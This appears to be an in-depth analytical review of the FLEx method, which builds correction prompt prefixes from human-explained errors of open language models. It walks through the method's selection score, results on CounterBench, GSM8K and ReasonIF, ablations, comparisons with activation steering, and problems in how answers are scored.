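| LLM Commands | GPT-4o mini | Commands in under 120 tokens, without reasoning or commentary | 31% |
| Crisp Lessons | Researchers | A few short, practical lessons | 24% |
| Single Directive | Researchers | One strict directive, with emphasis on the answer format | 10% |
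| LLM Paragraph | GPT-4o mini | One paragraph of commands in under 120 tokens | 3% |

One of the bullet-point summaries for CounterBench has five rules, which amount to the following:

- Make sure that the final answer agrees with the conclusion of the reasoning.
- When a rule contains "or", treat either cause as enough.
- For a question of the form "if not X", set X to false and work out what follows.
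- Use the observations in the question, except where the question changes the observed variable.
- Do not bring in probabilities where the rules are certain.

All five rules apply to the question about Blorn and Fizo, even though the annotator's explanation of that error covers only the second and third. The first rule fits the contradiction the annotator left out. It may come from the explanation of another error, but GPT-4o mini was also given the wrong responses, so it could have identified the contradiction itself. A FLEx prefix can therefore contain GPT-4o mini's own diagnoses as well as the annotators'.

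Some of the candidates are partly wrong. Two of the published examples for CounterBench include a rule that anything observed stays true in the imagined case unless the question changes it directly. This gives the right answer for the question above, because Plim stays true and leads to Jext. But if the question were about the absence of Blorn, the rule would give the wrong answer, because it would still keep Plim true. Without Blorn there would be no Fizo, so nothing would cause Plim, and Jext would not occur. Another candidate has the correct procedure, which is to use the observations to work out what actually happened, make the change, and then recompute everything that depends on it.

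Since GPT-4o mini produces correct and incorrect rules from the same kind of material, a good deal depends on which candidate FLEx selects.

### Choosing a summary with the score J

The selection method borrows an idea from activation steering. Turner and colleagues ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states during a new run changed its text to match. For example, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a similar vector for weddings, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. A difference between hidden states can therefore correspond to a meaningful difference in what the model writes.

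FLEx only measures such differences and does not add them to the model. For each explained error i, it computes how far the explanation moves the hidden state, and how far a candidate summary s moves it from the same starting point:

Δfᵢ = φ(xᵢ ⊕ rᵢ ⊕ fᵢ) − φ(xᵢ ⊕ rᵢ)

Δsᵢ = φ(xᵢ ⊕ rᵢ ⊕ s) − φ(xᵢ ⊕ rᵢ)

The model reads the question and its wrong response, followed by either the explanation or the summary. If the two shifts point in the same direction, the summary presumably affects the model in much the same way as the explanation that corrected its answer.

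FLEx compares the directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For instance, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, although one is twice as long as the other. Because length makes no difference, a summary that barely moves the hidden state can score as well as one that moves it as far as the explanation did.

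Each explanation represents a cluster, and some clusters contain more errors than others. FLEx gives each cluster a weight equal to its share of the errors, where |Cᵢ| is the number of errors in cluster i:

wᵢ = |Cᵢ| / (|C₁| + … + |Cₖ|).

The score of a summary is the weighted average of its cosine similarities,

J(s) = Σ wᵢ cos(Δfᵢ, Δsᵢ),

and the candidate with the highest J becomes the correction prefix.

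Suppose that a model's errors form three clusters of 50, 30 and 20, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Summary A has cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 with the three explanations, and summary B has 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then

J(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58

J(B) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.54.

FLEx chooses A, which closely matches the explanation of the most common errors but does little for the other errors. Without weights, A would average 0.47 and B would average 0.60, so FLEx would choose B.

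Weighting makes sense if new questions cause the same mix of errors as the training questions. If the cluster of 50 shrank to 20 in use and the cluster of 20 grew to 50, J would be 0.37 for A and 0.66 for B. The weights are also unreliable when there are few errors. With 13 errors, if k-means puts one error in a different cluster, both clusters' weights change by almost 8 percentage points.

The steering results support this method only indirectly. Turner and colleagues found that their vectors worked best when added in the middle layers, and the effect of the wedding vector declined after the sixth layer. FLEx uses the hidden state from the final layer, just before the model predicts the next token. That token follows an explanation in one case and a list of rules in the other, so the two shifts may differ partly because the texts take different forms.

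### Scored after a wrong answer, used before a new question

FLEx scores the 50 candidate summaries in a different setting from the one in which it uses the chosen summary. To compute J, it places each candidate after a question and a wrong answer. In use, the chosen summary comes at the end of the system prompt, before a question that the model has not yet tried to answer. J therefore gives higher scores to summaries that affect the model as a correction would after a mistake, although the prefix has to prevent the mistake.

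Some advice would help in only one of these positions. On a yes-or-no benchmark, "reconsider, and give the other answer" would correct every wrong answer it followed, but it would be useless before a new question because there is no earlier answer to change. The mismatch is less serious for the summaries that GPT-4o mini writes, which are mostly general rules that make sense in either position. But the formula for J does not penalise a candidate that works only after a mistake.

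Where a text sits in the prompt can matter a lot, even if its content stays the same. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an unchanged block of five worked examples between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks and found that the best position depended on the model. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights, the examples improved 42% of its GSM8K predictions when placed at the start of the system prompt, but only 11% at the end of the user's message. For the version with 70 billion weights, the same move raised the figure from 21.5% to 88%.

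Cobbina and Zhou's results make it risky to assume that a text will have the same effect in the system prompt as it does after a wrong answer. But they tested worked examples rather than rules, and they never placed the block after a wrong answer, so their results do not show how often J picks the wrong candidate. The end of the system prompt, where FLEx puts its prefix, was generally among the better positions for small models.

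A more direct method would be to put each candidate before the training questions and count the correct answers. This would test the summaries as prompt prefixes and show how many of the original errors each one corrects. FLEx verifies the individual explanations but has no such check for the finished prefix. However, the direct method takes much more computation. Fifty candidates would require 10,000 answers on CounterBench's training questions and more than 370,000 on GSM8K's, unless the researchers used only a sample. To compute J for seven explanations, the model only has to read 364 texts, without writing any answers. A compromise would be to use J to select the best five candidates and then test those on the 200 CounterBench training questions, which would take 1,000 answers.

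Many developers would need the direct method anyway, because the clustering and J both require the model's hidden states. Developers can normally read these only in models with open weights, such as the 11 in the study. With a closed model, a developer could still group the errors using a separate program that turns text into vectors, and have people explain one error from each group, but would have to choose among the summaries by trying them out.

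## How FLEx scores against other training-free methods

Avsian and colleagues tested the finished prefixes on eleven open models and three benchmarks, for 33 model-benchmark pairs. FLEx scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting in all 33. It beat every rival method in 17, though often narrowly, and was never the best method for the three smallest Qwen models.

### The benchmarks, models and rivals

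CounterBench has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about chains of invented causes, like the one about Blorn and Fizo. GSM8K has 1,319 school math word problems with numerical answers. ReasonIF has 300 questions, each with one of six kinds of instruction about how to write the reasoning, and a program checks whether the reasoning follows it. ReasonIF is meant for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The FLEx study tested ordinary language models, so the program checked the steps they wrote when asked to reason.

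Four of the models are from Google's Gemma-3 family and have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. The other seven are from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family and range from 0.5 to 72 billion. Qwen-7B, for example, is the Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

The comparison includes three methods besides FLEx and chain-of-thought prompting. In one of them, self-refinement, the model first answers as usual. It then gets a second prompt containing the question and its draft, with instructions to list what must change or reply "none". If it lists changes, it gets a third prompt with instructions to make them. There is only one round, and the model isn't told whether its draft was right.

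For retrieval, Avsian and colleagues ran each model on the training questions and kept its correct solutions. For each new question, a small search program finds the most similar training question and adds it to the prompt with the model's own solution. This is few-shot prompting with a single example.

For self-consistency, the model answers each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. The final answer is the most common one, or the first one if there is a tie.

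Self-refinement and self-consistency need no training questions, while retrieval needs training questions with known answers. FLEx needs those too, plus people who can explain the model's errors. FLEx was not compared with LEAP, TRAN or RICP, so the results do not show whether lessons written by a model would have worked as well as human explanations.

### Why voting cannot correct a recurring error

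Suppose that a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly with probability p each time. A vote over five independent answers is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The vote is right 84% of the time if p is 0.7, but only 16% of the time if p is 0.3, which is worse than not voting. With 25 votes, that 16% falls to about 2%. Voting makes recurring errors more likely because it amplifies the model's tendency to answer those questions wrongly.

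The effect of voting on a benchmark score therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Voting over five answers would raise a model's score from 70% to 84% if it had a 70% chance on every question, but would leave the score at 70% if it always got the same 70% of questions right. On CounterBench, Qwen-7B scored 69.9% with one answer and 69.0% with five, so most of its errors there were evidently recurring. The FLEx prefix raised its score to 78.0%.

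Self-consistency raised GSM8K scores by 3.6 points on average, more than any other method. Its voting works better on GSM8K because wrong answers can be any number. If two of the five answers are correct and the other three all differ, the correct answer wins.

Self-consistency is a weak baseline on ReasonIF, where voting had almost no effect. This is expected, because voting selects a final answer, while the score depends on how the reasoning is written. Avsian and colleagues checked the reasoning in the first response with the winning answer, and nothing makes that response more likely to have followed the instruction.

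### The scores

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, the best of the three competing methods, and FLEx, in that order. The letter shows which competing method was best: R for retrieval, V for voting (self-consistency) and S for self-refinement.

| Model | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1B | 49.8 / 51.1 V / 51.6 | 45.6 / 53.2 V / 46.0 | 35.3 / 46.3 R / 50.0 |
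| Gemma-4B | 64.9 / 69.7 R / 74.3 | 85.4 / 87.7 V / 86.1 | 50.0 / 58.0 R / 66.0 |
| Gemma-12B | 68.7 / 72.1 V / 84.9 | 93.4 / 94.0 V / 93.8 | 64.3 / 71.0 R / 74.0 |
| Gemma-27B | 76.0 / 78.2 V / 80.7 | 94.2 / 95.1 V / 95.5 | 75.0 / 77.3 R / 76.7 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 21.3 / 43.4 R / 42.6 | 24.8 / 40.2 R / 24.9 | 28.3 / 45.0 R / 35.3 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 39.3 / 49.7 R / 47.8 | 50.3 / 69.4 R / 53.4 | 30.3 / 48.0 R / 35.0 |
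| Qwen-3B | 50.5 / 61.3 R / 58.1 | 83.9 / 87.6 V / 84.8 | 36.3 / 44.7 S / 42.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 69.9 / 69.0 V / 78.0 | 90.2 / 93.0 V / 91.0 | 46.3 / 66.7 R / 67.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 74.0 / 78.3 R / 80.6 | 91.6 / 95.5 V / 94.8 | 71.3 / 75.3 R / 95.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 79.7 / 85.9 R / 84.6 | 92.1 / 94.8 R / 96.4 | 78.3 / 79.7 R / 96.3 |
| Qwen-72B | 82.8 / 86.5 R / 88.9 | 93.9 / 95.1 R / 95.7 | 87.0 / 85.3 S / 93.7 |

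FLEx was the best method for 7 of the 11 models on CounterBench, 3 on GSM8K and 7 on ReasonIF. Its average gains over chain-of-thought prompting were 8.7 points on CounterBench, 1.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on ReasonIF, compared with 5.6, 3.2 and about 8 for retrieval. Self-consistency also did better than FLEx on GSM8K.

The gains on ReasonIF may be so large because a few rules can cover much of the test. The test has only six kinds of instruction, in the same mix as the training questions. For example, a rule that variables in equations must also be in capitals applies to many of the test questions with a capital-letters instruction. GSM8K's questions aren't divided into a few kinds of instruction like this, and six of the models already scored above 90% on it, which left little room for improvement.

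Retrieval was the best method in seven of the nine comparisons on the three smallest Qwen models. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 50.3% to 69.4%. Small models may be better at imitating a solved problem than at applying a list of rules, and Llama-2 had similar trouble applying LEAP's principles. But size can't fully explain the results, because retrieval lowered Gemma-1B's GSM8K score from 45.6% to 38.0%.

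Part of the improvement in the smallest models probably comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Qwen-0.5B scored 21.3% on CounterBench, where random guessing would score about 50%, most likely because many of its responses lacked the required answer tags and were marked wrong. A solved example shows where the tags go, and a prefix can include an instruction to use them. FLEx and retrieval both doubled Qwen-0.5B's score, but neither reached 50%. Missing tags would also explain why self-consistency raised the score to 38.0%, even though voting should hurt a model that is usually wrong. Five attempts give the model more chances to produce an answer that the scoring program can read.

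### Error-rate reduction

Avsian and colleagues also report each gain as an error-rate reduction, the share of the baseline's errors that disappear. The largest reduction, 83%, comes from Qwen-32B on ReasonIF, where the score rose from 78.3% with chain-of-thought prompting to 96.3% with FLEx. The number of wrong responses fell from 65 to 11 out of 300. Retrieval, the best of the other methods, left 61 wrong.

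This was the highest of the 33 results, and only one other, Qwen-14B on ReasonIF, was above 80%. The averages were 24.6% on CounterBench, 16.0% on GSM8K and 33.8% on ReasonIF. The median of all 33 results was 22%.

Large models benefit more by this measure. On GSM8K, the prefix removed 0.1% of Qwen-0.5B's errors and 54% of Qwen-32B's, which fell from 104 to 48. On CounterBench, Qwen-0.5B gained more points than Qwen-72B (21.3 versus 6.1), but a smaller share of its errors was removed (27% versus 35%). The error reduction is more useful to someone who has to check or repair a model's mistakes, since it shows how much of that work remains.

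Like an accuracy gain, this is a net figure, and Avsian and colleagues do not report how many correct answers the prefixes spoiled.

### Which differences could be chance

A test of 300 questions gives only a rough measure of accuracy. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For a model that gets half of the ReasonIF questions right, the margin is 5.7 points in either direction, and at 75% it is 4.9 points. At 75% on the 1,000 questions of CounterBench it is 2.7 points.

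Both methods are tested on the same questions, so comparing them only on the questions where their results differ can be more precise than these margins suggest. Gemma-27B's gain on ReasonIF, from 75.0% to 76.7%, amounts to 5 questions. If the prefix had corrected 25 answers and spoiled 20, chance could easily explain the gain, since the net result of 45 changes typically varies by about 7. Qwen-32B's net gain of 54 questions is far too large for chance to explain.

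Many of FLEx's wins over rival methods are small. In 10 of its 17 wins, it led the next-best method by 4 points or less. On ReasonIF, it beat retrieval by 3 questions with Qwen-7B and lost to it by 2 with Gemma-27B. Repeating the experiment with new questions would probably change the count of 17 wins out of 33.

The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting is more reliable because FLEx scored higher for every model on every benchmark. By contrast, self-refinement scored below the baseline in 15 model-benchmark pairs, retrieval in 7 and self-consistency in 6. Still, each FLEx score comes from a single prefix. Another annotator, or another set of summaries from GPT-4o mini, would produce a different prefix and a different score, and the margins above do not account for this variation.

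### What each method costs

The FLEx prefix adds between 73 and 301 tokens to each prompt, and reading them takes less computation than writing the same number. Self-consistency requires five complete answers, or 1,500 written tokens if each answer takes 300. Self-refinement needs two calls for every question and a third when the model finds something to change. Retrieval needs only one answer, but the prompt has to include a solved example, and the developer has to keep a searchable collection of them.

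Most of the work in FLEx comes before the model answers its first question. Across the 33 pairs, annotators wrote at least 233 explanations that passed verification, about seven for each pair, and GPT-4o mini wrote 1,650 summaries. Writing seven explanations is little work for a product that will answer a million questions, but it may not be worthwhile for a task with only a few hundred. The developer may also have to repeat the work when changing models, unless the old prefix suits the new model.

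### Combining FLEx with its rivals

The prefix can go into the prompts of the other methods too. The next table shows each method's average score over the eleven models, without and with the prefix.

| Method | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 61.5 → 70.2 | 76.9 → 78.4 | 54.8 → 66.5 |
| Self-refinement | 62.1 → 69.0 | 77.4 → 78.2 | 56.0 → 64.6 |
| Retrieval | 67.1 → 69.2 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 62.7 → 62.7 |
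| Self-consistency | 65.6 → 71.6 | 80.5 → 81.2 | 54.7 → 66.5 |

Avsian and colleagues emphasise that adding FLEx improves the other methods. A developer who already has a FLEx prefix would instead want to know whether adding another method improves on FLEx alone, whose scores are in the first row.

Adding self-consistency to FLEx raised scores by 1.4 points on CounterBench and 2.8 on GSM8K. The two methods complement each other, since the FLEx prefix can correct some recurring errors and the majority vote can then remove random ones. The combination gave Qwen-72B its best CounterBench result, 90.9%, but left the ReasonIF average unchanged at 66.5%.

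Adding self-refinement to FLEx lowered its scores slightly on all three benchmarks. Adding retrieval raised them on GSM8K but lowered them considerably on ReasonIF. There, Qwen-32B scored 78.3% with neither the prefix nor a retrieved example, 96.3% with the prefix alone, and 74.0% with both. The retrieved example appears in the user's message, after the prefix and directly before the question. It may follow a different instruction from the one in the new question, in which case a model that imitates it would break the new instruction.

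### Why self-refinement gained so little

Self-refinement gained only 0.6 points on CounterBench, 0.5 on GSM8K and 1.2 on ReasonIF. This is consistent with evidence that models often fail to detect their own mistakes, even those they could correct.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the model's own response or into the user's message. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the given answer is 3. If the user had written the 3, the model pointed out the mistake. If the 3 was in its own response, it ended its turn without comment. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

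1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is 0 if the model corrects errors equally well in its own response and in the user's, and 1 if it never corrects its own but sometimes corrects the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These models could correct the errors but usually did not when the errors were in their own responses.

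The FLEx version of self-refinement should partly avoid this problem, because it puts the draft into the user's message. However, the errors in Tsui's main test were mostly planted, and models often fail to recognise mistakes they make on their own. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

These percentages roughly predict the FLEx result. On CounterBench, the eleven models got an average of 38.5% of the questions wrong with chain-of-thought prompting. If they caught and corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, they would gain between 1.7 and 4.2 percentage points. The actual gain was 0.6 points, and the review probably also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

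Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In their tests, Self-Refine, the method on which the FLEx version is partly based, raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% with a plain prompt to 91.7%. But chain-of-thought prompting alone, the baseline that Avsian and colleagues used, scored 92.0%, so self-refinement gained nothing over it on this benchmark.

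Self-Refine also outscored chain-of-thought prompting on the harder MATH benchmark, by 81.8% to 72.6%. Each of these tests used only about 100 questions. The results also varied greatly between methods of the same type. Reflexion, in which the model writes a reflection on its failure before it tries again, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points without outside tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. A model can discover that it was wrong from a search result or the output of a program, but it often misses the error when it only rereads its own reasoning. In FLEx, the annotator and the reference answer provide that outside information, but only once, during preparation.

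In Tsui's experiments, a much simpler intervention, adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the example conversations used to train ordinary models rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Avsian and colleagues did not test "Wait" as a baseline, though it would be a useful one because it adds only one token and needs no annotator.

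### Activation steering

Tsui also got models to correct their own errors through activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states. Avsian and colleagues did not compare FLEx with steering.

In its usual form, steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αz.

Here h is the original hidden state, z is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Often z is the average hidden state for texts that show the desired quality minus the average for texts that do not. Nothing changes if α is too small, and the text becomes incoherent or stops answering the question if α is too large.

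Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the standard comparison with prompting in *AxBench*. They tried to make two Gemma-2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. They steered each model at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

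Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, which learns its vector through training, averaged 0.543, and steering with the difference between averages scored 0.239. Steering with sparse autoencoders, which are programs trained to split hidden states into more interpretable parts, scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this last result understates how well sparse autoencoders can do. By choosing the parts more carefully, they came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but LoRA averaged only 0.615, still well below prompting.

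Steering has since improved. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's hidden states by subtracting the states without the prompt from those with it. They found that a prompt changes the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's effect, with a different strength for each token. On part of AxBench, this method scored 1.120 to prompting's 1.075 with Gemma-2-9B, and 0.871 to 0.731 with Gemma-2-2B.

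Prompting also beat steering in another of their tests, which is closer to ReasonIF because the model has to follow instructions about the format of its answer. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 85.7% and the best steering method 71.9%. Some of the instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "sections" cannot specify the number. When these instructions were excluded, steering at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models. Combining prompting with steering gave the highest score on the full test, 93.1%.

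Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that the gap between prompting and steering depends on how specific the request is. They tested models including Qwen-2.5-7B, which is also in the FLEx study. For broad aims, such as sounding enthusiastic, prompts with three examples averaged 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the best steering method averaged 2.8. When the answer had to contain a particular expression, such as the word "hooray", prompting scored 3.3 and steering 1.0. A correction prefix usually has to convey something specific, such as that either of two causes is enough, so this result favours text over vectors.

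All of these tests concern style and content rather than correct reasoning. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applied steering to reasoning. It recorded a model's internal signals before the model answered mathematics questions, and computed the direction that separates the questions it then answered correctly from those it got wrong. It then steered the model in that direction at a few selected points. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by an average of 16 points over a prompt that asked for a short answer without explanation. The steered models began to write out brief calculations, and their accuracy approached that of chain-of-thought prompting while using 20 to 70% fewer tokens.

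COMPASS approaches but generally does not beat chain-of-thought prompting, which is the relevant baseline for comparison with FLEx. A poor choice of where to steer can also greatly reduce accuracy, as when an older method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 40.8% to 23.6%.

There is at least one exception. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering on syllogisms, short arguments in which a model has to judge whether the conclusion follows, regardless of whether it sounds plausible. In every scenario, chain-of-thought prompting scored 12% to 64% lower than steering, in relative terms. Steering may suit this task because the errors are all of the same broad kind, so steering in one direction can help with many questions.

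None of these studies compares steering with a correction prefix. FLEx would make this comparison easy, because it already computes how each verified explanation shifts the model's hidden state. A researcher could average those shifts, add the average to the hidden states while the model answers new questions, and see whether this corrects as many answers as the prefix does.

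## Which parts of FLEx produce the gain, and whether it transfers

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much the result changes. Avsian and colleagues ran ablations on the main steps of FLEx with the same eleven models and three benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to chain-of-thought prompting alone.

| Version of the method | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
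|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLEx | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| Errors chosen at random | +3.5 | −5.6 | +2.4 |
| Unverified explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.7 |
| Correct solutions instead of explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Explanations not condensed | +2.2 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Summary with the median J | +2.8 | −0.6 | +5.6 |
| Summary with the lowest J | −0.1 | −2.1 | +1.9 |
| J without cluster weights | +3.5 | 0.0 | +6.8 |

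These averages come from the paper's per-model scores. Its summary tables give an overall gain of 8.95 points for the full method, but the three benchmark gains listed with that figure average 7.4. The tables' ReasonIF averages are also higher than those calculated from the per-model scores, by 1.6 points for the uncondensed explanations and about 0.2 points for the rest.

Every change lowered the average score on every benchmark. In the per-model scores, some of these losses come mostly from two very small models, and a different prefix can change a score by a surprising amount.

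### Which errors people explain

When Avsian and colleagues picked errors at random instead of taking one from each cluster, most of the gain on CounterBench and ReasonIF disappeared, and GSM8K accuracy fell below the baseline. Taking one error from each cluster scored higher than random selection in 28 of the 33 model-benchmark pairs.

Two models account for nearly all of the GSM8K loss. With random errors, Qwen-0.5B fell from 24.8% to 1.4% and Qwen-1.5B from 50.3% to 13.8%. The other nine models lost 0.2 points on average with random errors and gained 1.5 with clustered errors. Clustering therefore seems to help on GSM8K, but by less than 2 points for most models.

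ReasonIF allows a harder comparison, because its questions already have labels for the six kinds of instruction. Avsian and colleagues built prefixes from one error of each labelled kind, starting with the most frequent, and compared them with prefixes built from the same number of clusters. The cluster-based prefixes did better on average for every number from one to six. With six errors, they averaged 62.3%, compared with 49.7% for the label-based prefixes.

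The second figure, a 5-point drop compared with no prefix, is odd because choosing one error from each of the six kinds looks like an ideal way to build a prefix. Avsian and colleagues suggest that clustering picks up finer differences between failures than the labels do. But individual prefixes vary so much in quality that the labels may not be the cause.

### How much a score depends on the particular prefix

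This table shows the ReasonIF scores of four models as Avsian and colleagues added explained errors, one cluster at a time.

| Model | 1 error | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 28.3 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 27.3 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.0 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 64.3 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-27B | 68.7 | 76.7 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-72B | 78.3 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

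If each new explanation added a useful lesson, the scores would tend to rise from left to right. Qwen-72B nearly follows this pattern, but Qwen-3B doubles its score with the second error and loses the whole gain by the fourth. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the random choice of test questions cannot explain swings of 20 points or more. The label-based prefixes were even less stable. With them, Qwen-72B scored 87.7% with one error, 23.3% with two and 84.0% with three.

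For six models, the same experiment nearly repeats the main one. The elbow rule had chosen five or six clusters for them on ReasonIF, so the run with that number of clusters should have used the same errors as the full method. The scores still differed, typically by about 7 points. Qwen-14B scored 95.0% in the main comparison and 79.7% here, and Qwen-32B scored 96.3% and 90.7%, while Qwen-3B rose from 42.3% to 49.0%.

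If all eleven scores varied independently by that much, their average would still vary by only about 2 points, too little to explain the 9-point advantage of clustered over random errors on ReasonIF. But a single model's ReasonIF score is weak evidence of what another FLEx prefix would achieve, even one made from the same errors.

### Human explanations, machine explanations and solutions

To test the explanations, Avsian and colleagues replaced them with unverified ones that GPT-4o mini wrote. In a third version, they gave GPT-4o mini correct solutions to condense instead of explanations. Only the verified explanations raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that the gains come from good diagnoses of errors rather than from seeing correct answers.

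The two smallest Qwen models, Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-1.5B, again have a large effect on the averages. They account for about two thirds of the GSM8K loss from unverified explanations. On CounterBench, the other nine models gained on average, but these two lost enough to make the overall average a loss. Each cell below gives the average change for all eleven models, then for the other nine.

| Material for the summary | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
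|---|---|---|---|
| Verified explanations | +8.7 / +7.3 | +1.5 / +1.5 | +11.8 / +13.1 |
| Unverified explanations | −2.5 / +1.5 | −8.3 / −3.2 | −0.7 / −1.7 |
| Solutions only | +0.3 / +3.1 | −2.1 / −0.5 | −0.5 / −1.1 |

The paper is right to rank verified explanations first, since they remain clearly ahead for the nine larger models. It is too harsh about the alternatives on CounterBench, where both helped the larger models. The GSM8K loss from unverified explanations also extends beyond tiny models, since Qwen-32B fell from 92.1% to 83.3%.

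The comparison cannot isolate the effect of verification, because people wrote the verified explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified ones. GPT-4o mini was also a poor choice of expert for CounterBench. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, found that GPT-4o mini scored 50.4% on it with a plain prompt, about the same as guessing. On four of the five question types, it gave the same answer to every question. Explanations from such a model may well misdiagnose an error, whether or not anyone checks them.

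Separating the two causes would require testing two more versions, one with unverified human explanations and one with verified machine explanations. The first would take almost no extra work. Annotators revise an explanation when it fails the check, so their first drafts could serve as unverified human explanations of the same errors.

The result for solutions on ReasonIF is less informative than it looks, because the benchmark does not score the answer. Correct solutions could help only if they also followed the instructions about how to reason.

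### Missing answer tags

Some of the largest losses are probably formatting failures, because FLEx counts any response without answer tags as wrong. This is an inference, since the accuracy tables do not separate untagged responses from wrong answers, but several of the scores are hard to explain otherwise.

With unverified explanations, Qwen-0.5B scored 9.2% on CounterBench and Qwen-1.5B scored 10.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the readable answers were right half the time, only about a fifth of the responses were readable. Chen and colleagues found a similarly low score of 9.8% when they gave Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, a long set of reasoning instructions. They traced the score to unusable responses, which made up 82.4% of the total. Some were blank, some repeated the question, and others listed several yeses and noes.

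On GSM8K, Qwen-0.5B scored 24.8% without a prefix, but 1.4% with random errors, 0.9% with unverified explanations and 1.3% with uncondensed ones. These three prefixes contained different advice, so they are unlikely to have all damaged the model's arithmetic to the same degree. All three directly follow the request for answer tags at the end of the ordinary system prompt, so a small model may follow the later text and omit the tags. The summary instruction that produced almost a third of the chosen prefixes also specifies commands in a form suitable for JSON, a data format that uses braces and quotation marks. The published example is a JSON object, which a small model might imitate.

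Other studies confirm that unreadable answers are common in small models and depend on the prompt. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, a program failed to extract an answer from 14.5% of responses from the Gemma-3 model with 1 billion weights and 1.3% of those from the model with 27 billion. On an easy science test, it failed on almost none from either. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B sort 200 news articles into four categories. Their program could not read 19.5% of the answers when the prompt had no examples, and 76% when it had five. A better program raised the score for five examples from 0.256 to 0.785, where 1 is perfect.

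Dwivedi and Soni used only one dataset. They say the cause was long answers that gave the category inside a sentence, but the code they print for the first program would have found it there. Still, the size of the correction shows how misleading a score can be when nobody counts the unreadable answers.

Scoring problems also affect larger models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, under each of three prompts, Phi-4-Reasoning gave more than 220 responses to GSM8K questions with no extractable answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues reworded the prompts for a science test in twelve ways, and the measured accuracy of a Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90%. This spread almost disappeared when a second language model judged the answers by their meaning. On competition mathematics, where the scoring program could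 recognise equivalent expressions, ordinary scoring was as stable as scoring by a language model.

Alibaba's results raise a related doubt about the GSM8K gains. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for four of the larger models in the FLEx study, obtained with Alibaba's prompts and scoring.

| Model | Chain of thought in the FLEx study | With the FLEx prefix | Alibaba's score |
|---|---|---|---|
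| Qwen-7B | 90.2 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 92.1 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 93.9 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

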